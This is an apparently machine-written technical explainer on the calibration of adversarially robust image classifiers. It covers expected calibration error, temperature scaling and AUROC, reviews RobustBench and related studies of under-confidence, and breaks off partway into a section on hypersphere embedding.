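# Whether architectural changes improve the calibration of adversarially robust networks or only shift their confidence

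## What does it mean for a network's confidence to match its accuracy?

A neural network that classifies images gives each picture a class, such as "cat" or "ship", and a confidence in that class between 0 and 1. The network is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it classifies 100 pictures with a confidence of 0.8 each, about 80 of the classes should be correct. People need the confidence to decide which predictions to act on. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a diagnosis system that should pass the patient to a human doctor whenever its confidence is low.

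Networks trained to resist deliberate tampering with their input can have strange confidence levels. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) lists one that picks the right class for 85% of ordinary test pictures, but its calibration error implies an average confidence near 15%. A random guess among the ten possible classes would justify 10%. Some of the oddest levels come from networks with an unusual design, such as a last layer that normalises its inputs and weights, or an average over several networks. A single multiplication after training can raise or lower all of a network's confidences with no loss of accuracy, so a difference in level may mean very little, even if it looks like better or worse calibration.

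### Robust classifiers

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The class with the largest probability is the prediction, and that probability (here 0.67) is the confidence.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier misclassifies it, although a person would still see the same object. Researchers set a budget for the alteration in advance. An ℓ∞ budget limits how much any single colour value can change. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255 of the full range, or about 3%. An ℓ2 budget limits the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the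 squared changes to each value. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

In a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, an attacker with full access to the network searches for a harmful alteration in small steps. At each step, the attacker computes the direction in which the network's loss rises fastest, moves the picture slightly in that direction, and pulls the result back within the budget if it exceeds it. In adversarial training, engineers use an attack of this sort at each training step to perturb the training pictures, then adjust the network so that it classifies the perturbed pictures correctly.

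Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a network still gets right under attack. Any one attack gives only an upper bound on it, because a better attack might succeed where that one failed, and weak attacks have made many published defences look more robust than they are. AutoAttack, the standard test on the RobustBench leaderboard, therefore runs four attacks in sequence, each on the pictures that the earlier attacks failed on. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes, one looks for the smallest change that fools the network, and one searches using only the network's outputs. In the results that Croce and colleagues list for CIFAR-10, an ordinary network scores 94.78% on clean pictures and 0% under AutoAttack with the 8/255 budget. An early adversarially trained network scores 87.14% and 44.04%. RobustBench also offers many of its models for download, and the large comparisons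 of robust networks' confidence use them.

### Measuring the gap

Perfect calibration means that, for every value p, the predictions with confidence p are right a fraction p of the time. Nobody can check this exactly on a finite test set, because hardly any two pictures get the same confidence. The usual remedy is to sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare averages. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is

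ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

where n is the number of predictions, nₘ the number in bin m, accₘ the accuracy within that bin and confₘ the average confidence within it. Fifteen bins of equal width are customary. A smaller made-up case with 1,000 pictures shows the arithmetic:

| Confidence range | Pictures | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap × share of pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
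| 0.6 to 0.8 | 300 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.09. Overall accuracy is 0.85 and average confidence is 0.76, so the plain difference is also 0.09. The two measures are equal because accuracy exceeds confidence in every bin. If the top bin were only 86% accurate, its confidence would exceed its accuracy by as much as it now falls short. The ECE would still be 0.09, but the plain difference would shrink to 0.05.

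Errors can still cancel within a bin, even though they can't cancel between bins. Suppose half the pictures in the middle bin have confidence 0.65 and are right 80% of the time, while the other half have confidence 0.75 and are right 60% of the time. Both halves are off by 0.15, yet the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so it adds nothing to the ECE. This is a concern for networks with compressed confidences. If nearly all of a network's confidences fall into one or two of the fifteen bins, its ECE is little more than the difference between average confidence and accuracy, and it won't reveal finer errors until something spreads the confidences out.

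Narrower bins would catch more of this, but each would hold fewer pictures, so its average would be noisier. In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) call the binned estimates biased, meaning they are off on average, and inconsistent, meaning more data need not bring them to the true value. A small difference in ECE between two networks is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

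ECE is also a poor guide when accuracy is low. Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, warn that ECE values are hard to interpret when a model is right less than half the time. In an extreme case, a ten-class network that gives every class a probability of 0.1 and is right 10% of the time has an ECE of zero, even though it does no better than guessing. Attacks routinely push accuracy below one half, so the warning applies to many of the ECE values researchers measure on perturbed images.

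### Under-confident overall, or under-confident when right

A model is under-confident if its average confidence is below its accuracy, and over-confident if it is above. Papers on robust networks also use these words in another sense. Grabinski and colleagues define "over-confidence" as the average confidence on wrong predictions, and "under-confidence" as the average of one minus the confidence on correct ones. If we write o and u for these two quantities, A for the accuracy and C for the average confidence, then C = A(1 − u) + (1 − A)o.

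Correct predictions make up a share A of the total and have average confidence 1 − u. Wrong predictions make up the remaining 1 − A and have average confidence o. So

C = A(1 − u) + (1 − A)o

and subtracting A from both sides gives

C − A = o(1 − A) − uA.

A network with an accuracy of 0.85, u = 0.35 and o = 0.45 has an average confidence of 0.85 × 0.65 + 0.15 × 0.45 = 0.62, which is 0.23 below its accuracy. This network is under-confident in both senses. The shortfall on correct predictions contributes −0.30 to the gap, while wrong predictions contribute only +0.07 because they are rare.

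A calibrated network with the same accuracy might have an average confidence of 0.55 when it is wrong. Because calibration requires C = A, uA must equal o(1 − A), so u is 0.55 × 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.10. The network therefore has an "under-confidence" of about 0.10 on its correct predictions even though it is calibrated. In any calibrated network, a fraction p of the predictions made with confidence p are right, and each of these falls short of certainty by 1 − p. The other 1 − p are wrong, and each has a confidence of p. The right predictions contribute p(1 − p) to uA and the wrong ones contribute the same amount to o(1 − A), so both quantities can be zero only if the network is always certain.

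Grabinski and colleagues write that ideally both o and u should be zero. That describes a perfect oracle, though a ten-class softmax cannot reach it because its largest probability is never below 0.1. It is misleading as a standard for calibration, because a network with a lower o than its rival may have confidence that better distinguishes its errors from its correct predictions, or may simply have lower confidence on everything, in which case u rises as o falls. Telling these cases apart requires reading o and u together with the accuracy, and the identity shows how to do so.

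Grabinski and colleagues also cite a bound, which is that the absolute value of o(1 − A) − uA is at most the ECE. By the identity, that expression is the difference between average confidence and accuracy. As in the binned example, this overall gap is therefore never larger than the ECE, and it can be smaller when errors in different bins offset each other.

### Rescaling with one number

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax:

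pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zₖ is the logit of class k. With logits of 2, 1 and 0, the original confidence is 0.67. A temperature of 2 lowers it to 0.51 and a temperature of 0.5 raises it to 0.87. The order of the classes never changes, so the predicted class and the accuracy stay the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the largest probability for a given input always rises as T falls. It also proves that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits guaranteed to keep every prediction. Temperature scaling is therefore useful for comparing models, because it adjusts their confidence without changing their predictions.

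To fit T, one computes the network's logits once on labelled pictures it did not train on, then searches for the T that minimises the log loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. The loss is convex in 1/T and has a single minimum as long as the network misclassifies at least one of the pictures. With no errors, the best T would be zero, which would make the network certain of every prediction, but this is not a problem in practice because robust networks make plenty of errors. Another option is to pick the T at which average confidence equals accuracy, which sets C − A to zero directly.

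Guo and colleagues cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, from 16.53% to 1.26% by fitting a single number, the temperature. Matrix scaling, which applies a full linear transformation to the logits and so has thousands of parameters to fit, raised the ECE to 25.49% because it overfitted the small held-out set. When they allowed a separate multiplier for each class, the fitted multipliers were nearly equal. Most of the miscalibration in the ordinary networks they studied came from the overall scale of the logits.

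Mattei and Loureiro trace the idea to the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 used the same parameter to test the calibration of yes-or-no forecasts. Cox wrote that forecasts whose probabilities need to be sharper (a fitted T below 1) "show the right general pattern of variation, but do not vary enough". This is a good description of a network whose only problem is under-confidence.

A temperature cannot treat correct and wrong predictions differently. Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* that, in an over-confident network, a T above 1 corrects the average by lowering every confidence, including those of correct predictions that were already too low. In an under-confident network, a T below 1 raises every confidence, including those of wrong predictions. For the earlier network with u = 0.35 and o = 0.45, such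 a temperature can close the gap of 0.23. But if u falls to 0.10, the identity puts o at about 0.57, so calibration has worsened the measure that some papers call over-confidence.

### Telling right from wrong

One temperature moves all confidences the same way, so how well they separate correct predictions from errors is more telling. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which predictions are right, and 1 means perfect separation.

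Proper scores also depend on calibration. A proper score is a loss that a forecaster minimizes, on average, by stating the true probabilities. The log loss and the Brier score are both proper. The Brier score is the squared distance between the stated probabilities and the true label written as ones and zeros. These scores do not measure calibration directly, as *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes, and a network trained on one can still be badly calibrated. But they split into two parts. Calibration error comes from attaching the wrong probabilities to the network's outputs, and refinement error comes from giving the same output to cases from different classes. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), DeGroot and Fienberg showed in 1983 that this split holds for proper scores in general.

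Berta and colleagues define the two parts of the loss in a way that makes them easy to estimate. Refinement error is the loss that would remain after the best possible remapping of the network's outputs, and calibration error is the amount by which that remapping lowers the loss. In practice, they use temperature scaling to approximate the best remapping. The log loss after scaling estimates refinement error, and the drop in log loss estimates calibration error. Temperature scaling is the best remapping only under special assumptions, such as a two-class problem in which each class's logits are normally distributed. Otherwise, some calibration error remains after scaling and is counted as refinement error.

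Two hypothetical classifiers, each choosing between two classes and each right 85% of the time, illustrate what these measures capture. The first gives every prediction a confidence of 0.60, so its ECE is 0.25 and its log loss is 0.57. A temperature of 0.23 raises every confidence to 0.85, which reduces the ECE to zero and the log loss to 0.42. Its AUROC is 0.5 before and after, because all its predictions have the same confidence. The second gives 0.98 to half its predictions, of which 98% are right, and 0.72 to the other half, of which 72% are right. Its ECE is also zero, but its log loss is 0.35 and its AUROC is about 0.75. Rescaling the first classifier completely removes the second's large advantage in raw ECE. The second still has an advantage that ECE does not measure, because its confidence helps identify which answers are more likely to be wrong.

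Temperature scaling leaves the AUROC unchanged when there are two classes, but with more than two it can reorder inputs by confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives a three-class example in which one picture has logits of −2, −3 and −3 and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. At T = 1 their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512, but at T = 3 they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second picture now ranks higher. This happens because the closest competing class almost alone determines the confidence at a low temperature, while all the competing classes count about equally at a high one. Lowering the temperature can also reorder inputs. In a four-class example in *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), the order of three images changes when T falls to 0.3, and changes differently when T rises to 3.

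Temperature scaling usually has little effect on how predictions rank by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot argue that two predictions swap places only if their logits are finely tuned, and in their experiments on CIFAR-100 temperature scaling improved the ECE while leaving the ability to set aside doubtful predictions largely unchanged. But *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that dividing the logits by an extreme temperature of about 15 lowered the average AUROC of ten networks from 0.841 to 0.789. Very low confidences also call for extreme temperatures, but ones far below 1. If nine competing classes share the remainder equally, raising a confidence of 0.15 to 0.85 takes a T of about 0.12. It is safer to compute the AUROC before and after scaling than to assume it stays the same.

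### A test for a mere shift

To judge an architectural change, we can measure calibration with and without it, fit a separate temperature for each model on held-out images, then measure calibration again on the test images and compare the AUROCs. If a difference in calibration disappears once each model has its own temperature, it was only a shift in confidence. Any difference that remains in the ECE, proper scores or ranking is a real improvement or loss.

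Researchers in other areas already work this way. *A Controlled Audit of Architectural Complexity in Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Organ Ultrasound Classification* (2026), which studies a similar question about medical images, fits one temperature per model and training run on a separate 5% of the data, and computes ECE, log loss and Brier score from both the raw and the rescaled probabilities. It also reports the quality of the confidence ranking before and after scaling, because scaling may change that ranking.

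Differences in accuracy and the choice of temperature can still complicate the comparison. A change in architecture often changes accuracy, and a more accurate network will usually have a lower log loss after scaling even if its confidence is no better at flagging errors, so the proper scores should be read alongside accuracy and AUROC. Croce and colleagues chose their temperature by a grid search that minimised the ECE itself, and they describe no held-out set for it. With only one number to fit, the effect is probably small, but their ECEs after rescaling are likely to be a little lower than a user would see on new images.

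## Are adversarially trained networks under-confident when they are right?

Most of the well-known robust networks for CIFAR-10 are under-confident when they are right, at least on clean images. Their average confidence is well below their accuracy. In the identity C − A = o(1 − A) − uA, the term for wrong predictions, o(1 − A), can only raise average confidence, so the shortfall has to come from correct predictions. The two large studies of public robust models disagree about whether this makes calibration worse. Croce and colleagues found robust networks worse calibrated than ordinary ones, while Grabinski and colleagues reported that they are better calibrated. On CIFAR-10, the disagreement is due to one figure for ordinary networks, which cannot be an ECE in the usual sense.

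### The RobustBench measurements

When Croce and colleagues ran their calibration study, RobustBench held 39 CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks and 17 trained against ℓ2 attacks. All were residual networks (ResNets), in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, or wider versions of these (WideResNets). The researchers used the usual 15 bins for the ECE. In a grid search for each model's best temperature, they tried temperatures from 0.001 to 1 in steps of 0.001, along with the reciprocal of each. The best temperature never fell at the edge of this range, even for the models with the most extreme confidences.

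The ℓ∞ models had an average ECE of 21%, against 4% for the ordinary network. One model with a normalised last layer reached 70%, but if the average covers all 39 models, excluding that one would lower it by just over a percentage point. Nearly every robust model needed a temperature below 1, which means it was under-confident. The only over-confident models were the ordinary network and a robust network by Ding and colleagues, who tried to maximise each picture's distance from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, instead of training against attacks of a fixed size.

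An average shortfall of this size implies a lot of doubt about correct answers. Suppose a robust network has an accuracy of 0.87, which is typical, and an average confidence 0.21 lower. If its average confidence on wrong predictions is 0.45, then u = (0.21 + 0.13 × 0.45) / 0.87 = 0.31, so its average confidence on correct predictions is 0.69. A calibrated network with the same accuracy would have a u of about 0.08. The 0.45 is a guess, but the result depends little on it because wrong predictions are rare. Values from 0.1 to 0.66 give a u between 0.26 and 0.34. The calculation treats the ECE as the difference between accuracy and average confidence, and the two should be close for a strongly under-confident network.

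Rescaling removed most of the gap between robust and ordinary networks, though not all of it. Croce and colleagues concluded that calibration also deserves attention during training. Some of the remainder may have more to do with accuracy than with how well the confidences are arranged. In a bin where confidence exceeds accuracy, the difference is at most the bin's error rate. In a bin where accuracy exceeds confidence, it is at most one minus the confidence. Adding these up over all bins gives

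ECE ≤ (1 − A) + (1 − C).

A network whose accuracy and average confidence are both 0.95 cannot have an ECE above 0.10. If both are 0.87, the maximum is 0.26, so a rescaled robust network has a higher maximum ECE than a rescaled ordinary one.

Most of the ℓ2 models were also under-confident, and all but two were worse calibrated than the ordinary network both before and after rescaling. A model by Engstrom and colleagues had a raw ECE of 1.41%, against 3.71% for the ordinary network, but it lost this advantage once each network was rescaled with its own temperature. By the test for a mere shift, its advantage was only a shift in confidence. A model by Gowal and colleagues came out ahead only after rescaling, with 1.00% against 1.11%. This is a tie, because the sampling error in accuracy alone is about 0.3 percentage points on 10,000 test pictures. The over-confident ℓ2 models were again the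 ordinary network and those trained to maximise the margin, one by Ding and colleagues and one by Rony and colleagues.

### Robust networks and their ordinary twins

Croce and colleagues compared many robust models with a single ordinary one, whereas Grabinski and colleagues paired each robust model with an ordinary one. They collected 71 robust checkpoints (saved sets of trained weights) from the ℓ∞ leaderboards for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each CIFAR architecture, they trained an ordinary network for 125 passes through the data, without adversarial examples or extra images. Their own ImageNet training went poorly, so they used an existing ordinary network for that dataset.

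Each robust network and its ordinary partner share an architecture, but they differ in more than adversarial training. Many of the robust networks had extra training images, and the common training recipe did not suit every architecture. One very large robust WideResNet classifies 91.10% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 87.91% for its ordinary partner. Robust training normally lowers clean accuracy, so this ordinary network is probably weaker than it could have been.

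Grabinski and colleagues computed each network's average confidence on correct and on wrong predictions. On clean CIFAR-10 images, ordinary networks had high confidence in both cases, and robust networks generally had lower confidence. Two architectures, one with a normalised last layer and one an ensemble, had unusually low confidence with or without adversarial training.

They also examined how well confidence separates correct predictions from errors. On clean pictures, the curves for robust and ordinary networks nearly coincide when averaged over all the models. Two of the individual comparisons, in which the robust network has standard building blocks, slightly favour the ordinary one:

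| Architecture | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, robust |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 0.896 | 0.852 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 0.933 | 0.885 |

On clean images, adversarial training lowered confidence without making it a better indicator of errors, and in these two cases made it a slightly worse one. This is roughly what one would expect if the training only shifted confidence.

The ImageNet comparison is much smaller, with five robust networks and one ordinary ResNet-50. The ordinary network is 76% accurate on clean images, and the robust ones range from 53% to 68%. Grabinski and colleagues found that the ordinary network had both the highest confidence on wrong predictions and the highest ECE. Adversarial training may well have improved raw calibration here, since over-confidence is a bigger problem for a network that is wrong a quarter of the time, and lowering its confidence would help. The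 ordinary network also had the best precision-recall curve for picking out correct predictions, but more accurate networks have an advantage on that measure, so the result is weak evidence about ranking quality. The researchers declined to generalise from so few models.

### The ECE of 0.67

For CIFAR-10, Grabinski and colleagues report these average ECEs:

| Networks | Clean pictures | Under a PGD attack |
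|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Robust | 0.19 | 0.27 |

The clean figure for robust networks is close to the 21% from RobustBench. The figure for ordinary networks is about 17 times the 4% that Croce and colleagues measured, and other measurements are also near 4%. *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability* (Augustin, Meinke and Hein, 2020) reports 4.8% for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network before rescaling, and *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* (2021) gives 2.9%.

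An ECE of 0.67 is also arithmetically impossible for networks like these. If confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, the ECE cannot be larger than the error rate. All but one of the ordinary CIFAR-10 networks in the study are right more than 85% of the time, which would limit their ECE to 0.15. Even without over-confidence in every bin, a network with an accuracy of 0.92 could only have an ECE of 0.67 if its average confidence were 0.41 or lower, by the bound above. But Grabinski and colleagues describe their ordinary networks as highly confident in all their predictions.

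One possible explanation is that the figure is the average confidence on wrong predictions. Under a PGD attack, ordinary networks get almost everything wrong, so their ECE and their confidence on wrong predictions should be nearly equal, and 0.68 is plausible for both. On clean images, the two should differ widely, yet the reported number is almost the same as under attack. The wording also suggests that the two measures were confused. The paper introduces its bar chart of ECEs as showing a decrease in over-confidence. In an earlier workshop version, Grabinski and colleagues wrote that robust models have "a significantly lower overconfidence", which the later version changes to "a significantly lower ECE".

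But this reading does not fit the robust networks. It would put their average confidence on wrong predictions at 0.19, barely above the ten-class minimum of 0.1, and the match with the ECE from RobustBench would be a coincidence.

Another possibility is that these averages don't use the usual ECE formula. Grabinski and colleagues define a family of calibration errors, computed by raising each bin's gap to a power p, averaging the results, and taking the p-th root. The usual ECE has p = 1. Larger powers give more weight to the worst bins, and in the limit only the largest gap counts. But with p = 2, an over-confident network with an error rate of 0.08 could have a calibration error of at most the square root of 0.08, or 0.28, so the power would have to be much larger. The paper and its appendix don't give the power or the number of bins used for these averages, so it is unclear what the researchers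 computed.

The CIFAR-100 results do not support a general improvement either. The average clean ECE is 0.31 for ordinary networks and 0.30 for robust ones, a small difference compared with the spread among models. Under PGD, robust networks have the higher average, 0.23 against 0.22, although Grabinski and colleagues write in the table's caption that robust models have a significantly lower ECE on all samples. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that robust models are "not always better calibrated", especially on clean data.

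The RobustBench result that robust ℓ∞ networks usually have worse raw calibration on clean CIFAR-10 images is therefore the one to rely on. Grabinski and colleagues' other findings, on ranking and on the confidence of correct and wrong predictions, do not depend on the doubtful figure.

### Less over-confident and under-confident at once

The two studies also use different words for partly the same facts. By "less over-confident", Grabinski and colleagues mean lower confidence on errors, while Croce and colleagues call a network under-confident if its best temperature is below 1. A network can easily be both. In this made-up pair, the robust network is the one from the calculation above:

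| | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence | Average minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.95 | 0.985 | 0.75 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Robust | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.66 | −0.21 |

The robust network is much less confident than the ordinary one both when it is wrong and when it is right, and it is right far more often than it is wrong. If a hospital sent every case with a confidence below 0.8 to a doctor, doctors would see too few of the ordinary network's mistakes but would have to review a large share of the robust network's correct diagnoses. A lower threshold for the robust network would reduce those reviews, but more of its errors would also go unreviewed.

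Rescaling would also remove most of the robust network's apparent advantage of being less confident when it is wrong. If a temperature below 1 raised its average confidence to 0.87 and its confidence on correct predictions to 0.90, its confidence on wrong predictions would rise to 0.67, not far below the ordinary network's 0.75.

### Why adversarial training lowers confidence

Adversarially trained networks are probably under-confident because training fits their confidence to attacked pictures, which they get wrong much more often than clean ones. A robust network's output also changes only gradually as the picture changes, so the network cannot be much more confident on a clean picture than on an almost identical attacked one. This explanation is an inference, though several of its steps have support.

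The first step follows from the log loss. If we multiply all of a network's logits by a number s, its loss on one picture is

log Σⱼ exp(s zⱼ) − s z_y

where z_y is the logit of the true class. At s = 1, the slope of this loss with respect to s is Σⱼ pⱼ zⱼ − z_y, the probability-weighted average of the logits minus the true class's logit. Training can change s freely by enlarging or shrinking the weights of the last layer, so it should end near a point where the slope averages zero over the training pictures. Temperature scaling looks for the same point, so on those pictures the best temperature would be about 1.

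In adversarial training, those pictures are the attacked ones. The attacker's best alteration also depends on s, but near the worst case a small change in the alteration barely changes the loss. On clean pictures, the true class usually has a larger lead over the others. The average slope is then negative, so a larger s would lower the loss, and the best temperature is below 1.

A made-up example with two classes shows how large the effect can be. Under attack, a network has a confidence of 0.70 in every prediction and is right 70% of the time, so it is calibrated. In log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), a confidence of 0.70 is 0.85. If the attack lowered the log-odds of the true class by 1 on every picture, then without the attack the true class has log-odds of 1.85 on 70% of the pictures, for a confidence of 0.86. On the other 30%, which the attacker had pushed just over the decision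 boundary, it has log-odds of 0.15, for a confidence of 0.54. The network now gets every picture right, but its average confidence has risen only from 0.70 to 0.77, because a small change in log-odds can correct a prediction without making the network confident in it.

This requires the network's output to change slowly near each picture. Croce and colleagues measured the smoothness of the RobustBench models and found that robust networks are considerably smoother than ordinary ones with the same architecture. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) gives a mathematical analysis in which an attack reduces the top logit's lead by an amount that grows with the square of that lead, so very large leads are especially fragile. Large leads also produce confidences near 1. Training a network to withstand attacks therefore favors logits that are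 closer together, apart from any need for its confidence to match its accuracy on attacked pictures.

Overfitting has the opposite effect. Once an ordinary network classifies almost every training picture correctly, further training keeps lowering the loss by increasing the logits, which leaves the network over-confident on new pictures. The same happens in adversarial training to the extent that the network memorizes its attacked training pictures. Whether a robust network ends up under-confident should depend on which effect is stronger. Many of the best RobustBench models rely on early stopping, weight averaging or extra data, which all limit overfitting and may partly explain why these models are so under-confident.

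Training against a fixed budget includes pictures that the network cannot classify correctly once the attacker has altered them, and the loss penalises high confidence on those. Ding and colleagues adapted the size of the alteration to each picture, so their margin-maximising models trained on fewer such cases. This could explain why the models kept more of an ordinary network's over-confidence, though nobody has shown that it does.

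### Evidence from mixed training data

Augustin and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that a network's confidence depends on the mix of pictures it trains on. For some of their networks, half the training pictures were attacked CIFAR-10 pictures with their usual labels. The other half came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of small photographs, and had a target of equal probability for all ten classes. This was meant to keep the networks' confidence low on unfamiliar pictures, even when an attacker tries to raise it.

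Before rescaling, these networks were very under-confident on CIFAR-10, with best temperatures of 0.41 and 0.43. But they were much better calibrated on a mixture like the one they had trained on. The researchers compared the ECE on CIFAR-10 test pictures with the ECE on an even mix of CIFAR-10 pictures and outside pictures with random labels:

| Training | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on the mixture |
|---|---|---|
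| Adversarial, CIFAR-10 only | 1.1% | 24.2% |
| Adversarial, CIFAR-10 and outside pictures | 20.0% | 6.6% |

Each network did better on the kind of data it had trained on. Training on outside pictures therefore appears to ruin calibration in the first column but to work very well in the second.

The comparison supports the explanation for ordinary adversarial training only by analogy, because the pictures meant to get low confidence here are unrelated photographs, not attacked versions of the test pictures. The analogy is strengthened by a far weaker effect on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Augustin and colleagues attribute this to the network easily telling the unrelated photographs from house numbers, which lets it have low confidence on the photographs without losing confidence on the house numbers. Attacked pictures, by contrast, differ from clean ones by a barely visible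 alteration, so a robust network has little chance to lower its confidence on them alone.

### The size of the budget

If attacked pictures are the source of the caution, then a larger budget should bring a lower best temperature. Augustin and colleagues trained networks with two ℓ2 budgets, and the temperatures that minimised ECE on their validation pictures are mostly in line with this:

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
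|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.61 | 1.39 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.43 | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| SVHN | 1.01 | 0.57 | 0.86 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.17 | 0.96 | 1.01 |

The budgets were 0.25 and 0.5, except on Restricted ImageNet, a nine-class version of ImageNet with larger pictures, where they were 1.75 and 3.5. In every row, both robust networks have a lower temperature than the ordinary one. The temperature also falls as the budget grows on the two CIFAR datasets. It does not on SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, but the fitted temperatures are less informative there. On SVHN, the temperature of 0.57 only lowered the ECE from 0.8% to 0.6%. On Restricted ImageNet, the researchers trained on equal parts clean and adversarial pictures, which should weaken the effect.

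The choice of validation data probably explains much of the apparent conflict between the CIFAR-10 row and RobustBench. Both robust networks in that row have temperatures above 1 and so look over-confident, but Augustin and colleagues fitted those temperatures on CIFAR-10.1, a later set of 2,000 similar pictures. Networks tend to be less accurate on these pictures, which makes the same confidences look too high. On the original test set, the network with the larger budget had an ECE of 1.1% without rescaling and 2.2% in the main results, which use rescaling, so the fitted temperature appears to have made its calibration slightly worse. Augustin and colleagues also tested what seems to be the same Engstrom model that did so well on RobustBench. It needed a temperature of 1.20 on CIFAR-10.1, but Croce and colleagues do not count it among the over-confident models on the original test set.

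Under-confidence may not appear at all when the perturbation budget is small. *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions* concerns networks trained to cope with noise, blur and similar corruptions, for which much smaller perturbations than those on the RobustBench leaderboard work best. Adversarial training raised ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images from 2.9% to between 3.7% and 4.0%, depending on the method. But all of the CIFAR-10 networks were still over-confident, with best temperatures mostly between 1.2 and 1.5, presumably because the attacks used in training were too weak to outweigh the usual over-confidence.

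The low raw ECE of some ℓ2 models may therefore be partly coincidence. At a moderate perturbation budget, over-confidence from overfitting and under-confidence from training on adversarial images can roughly cancel, leaving the network's confidence near the right scale without correction. Consistent with this, the Engstrom model loses its advantage after rescaling.

### Newer and larger models

More recent work covers a wider range of networks, but most of it does not measure under-confidence directly. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025) tested 326 ImageNet models, including many vision transformers. For 11 models, they compared an adversarially trained version with a standard one. Average calibration error rose from 0.0056 to 0.0068 with adversarial training, while accuracy fell from 82% to 74%.

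These errors can't be compared with the ECEs above because Hesse and colleagues combined the ECE with a second measure, which covers the probabilities of all 1,000 classes. Nearly all of those probabilities are close to zero, so the combined values are tiny. The increase is weak evidence, since it is significant only at a lenient threshold of 0.2. Ordinary networks differ from one another by more than this increase, and a standard ResNet-50 in the same study has an error of 0.0021. Across all 326 models, the researchers found no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration. They note that their trend runs against the improvement Grabinski and colleagues found for ResNets, and suggest that the smaller and older selections of models in earlier studies can lead to contradictory findings.

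An unsigned calibration error does not show whether the robust ImageNet models are under-confident, or over-confident because they make more mistakes. The evidence for under-confidence still comes mainly from residual networks on small images, with ℓ∞ perturbation budgets of 8/255.

Cheng, Modi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack*, write that under-confidence has rarely received attention. They propose an "inverse" attack that searches for pictures on which a network is less confident than it should be, and add those pictures to the training data alongside ordinary adversarial examples. Work on CLIP, which classifies pictures by matching them with text, has instead focused on attacked inputs. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports ECE under AutoAttack with a budget of 2/255.

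In the most recent comparison, *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) tested a range of adversarial training methods with the same architectures and data augmentation. They measured how many errors remain as the least confident predictions are discarded. Several methods improved robust accuracy but made confidence worse at ranking correct predictions above errors, which rescaling would do little to fix.

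## What does normalising the last layer do to confidence?

The RobustBench model with a calibration error of 70% comes from *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020). Its logits are cosines, so they lie between −1 and 1, and a softmax over ten numbers in that range can't give any class a high probability. Multiplying all the cosines by one constant removes this limit, so most of the 70% is only a shift in confidence. But normalising the last layer also changes what a network learns, and there is very little evidence on whether that change helps or harms calibration.

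### From logits to cosines

Before its last layer, a classifier turns each picture into a list of numbers called the feature vector, z. The last layer holds a weight vector Wₖ for each class k and a constant bₖ, and computes the logit Wₖ·z + bₖ. The product can be written as

Wₖ·z = ‖Wₖ‖ × ‖z‖ × cos θₖ

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector and θₖ is the angle between Wₖ and z. A logit can therefore be large because the class has a long weight vector, because the picture has a long feature vector, or because the two point in similar directions.

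Hypersphere embedding keeps only the directions of z and each Wₖ. It divides z by its length (feature normalisation), divides each Wₖ by its length (weight normalisation), and drops the constants bₖ, so the logit of class k becomes cos θₖ. The method is named after the sphere of radius one on which all the normalised feature vectors end.

During training, Pang and colleagues also use an angular margin m and a scale s. The loss on a picture of class y is

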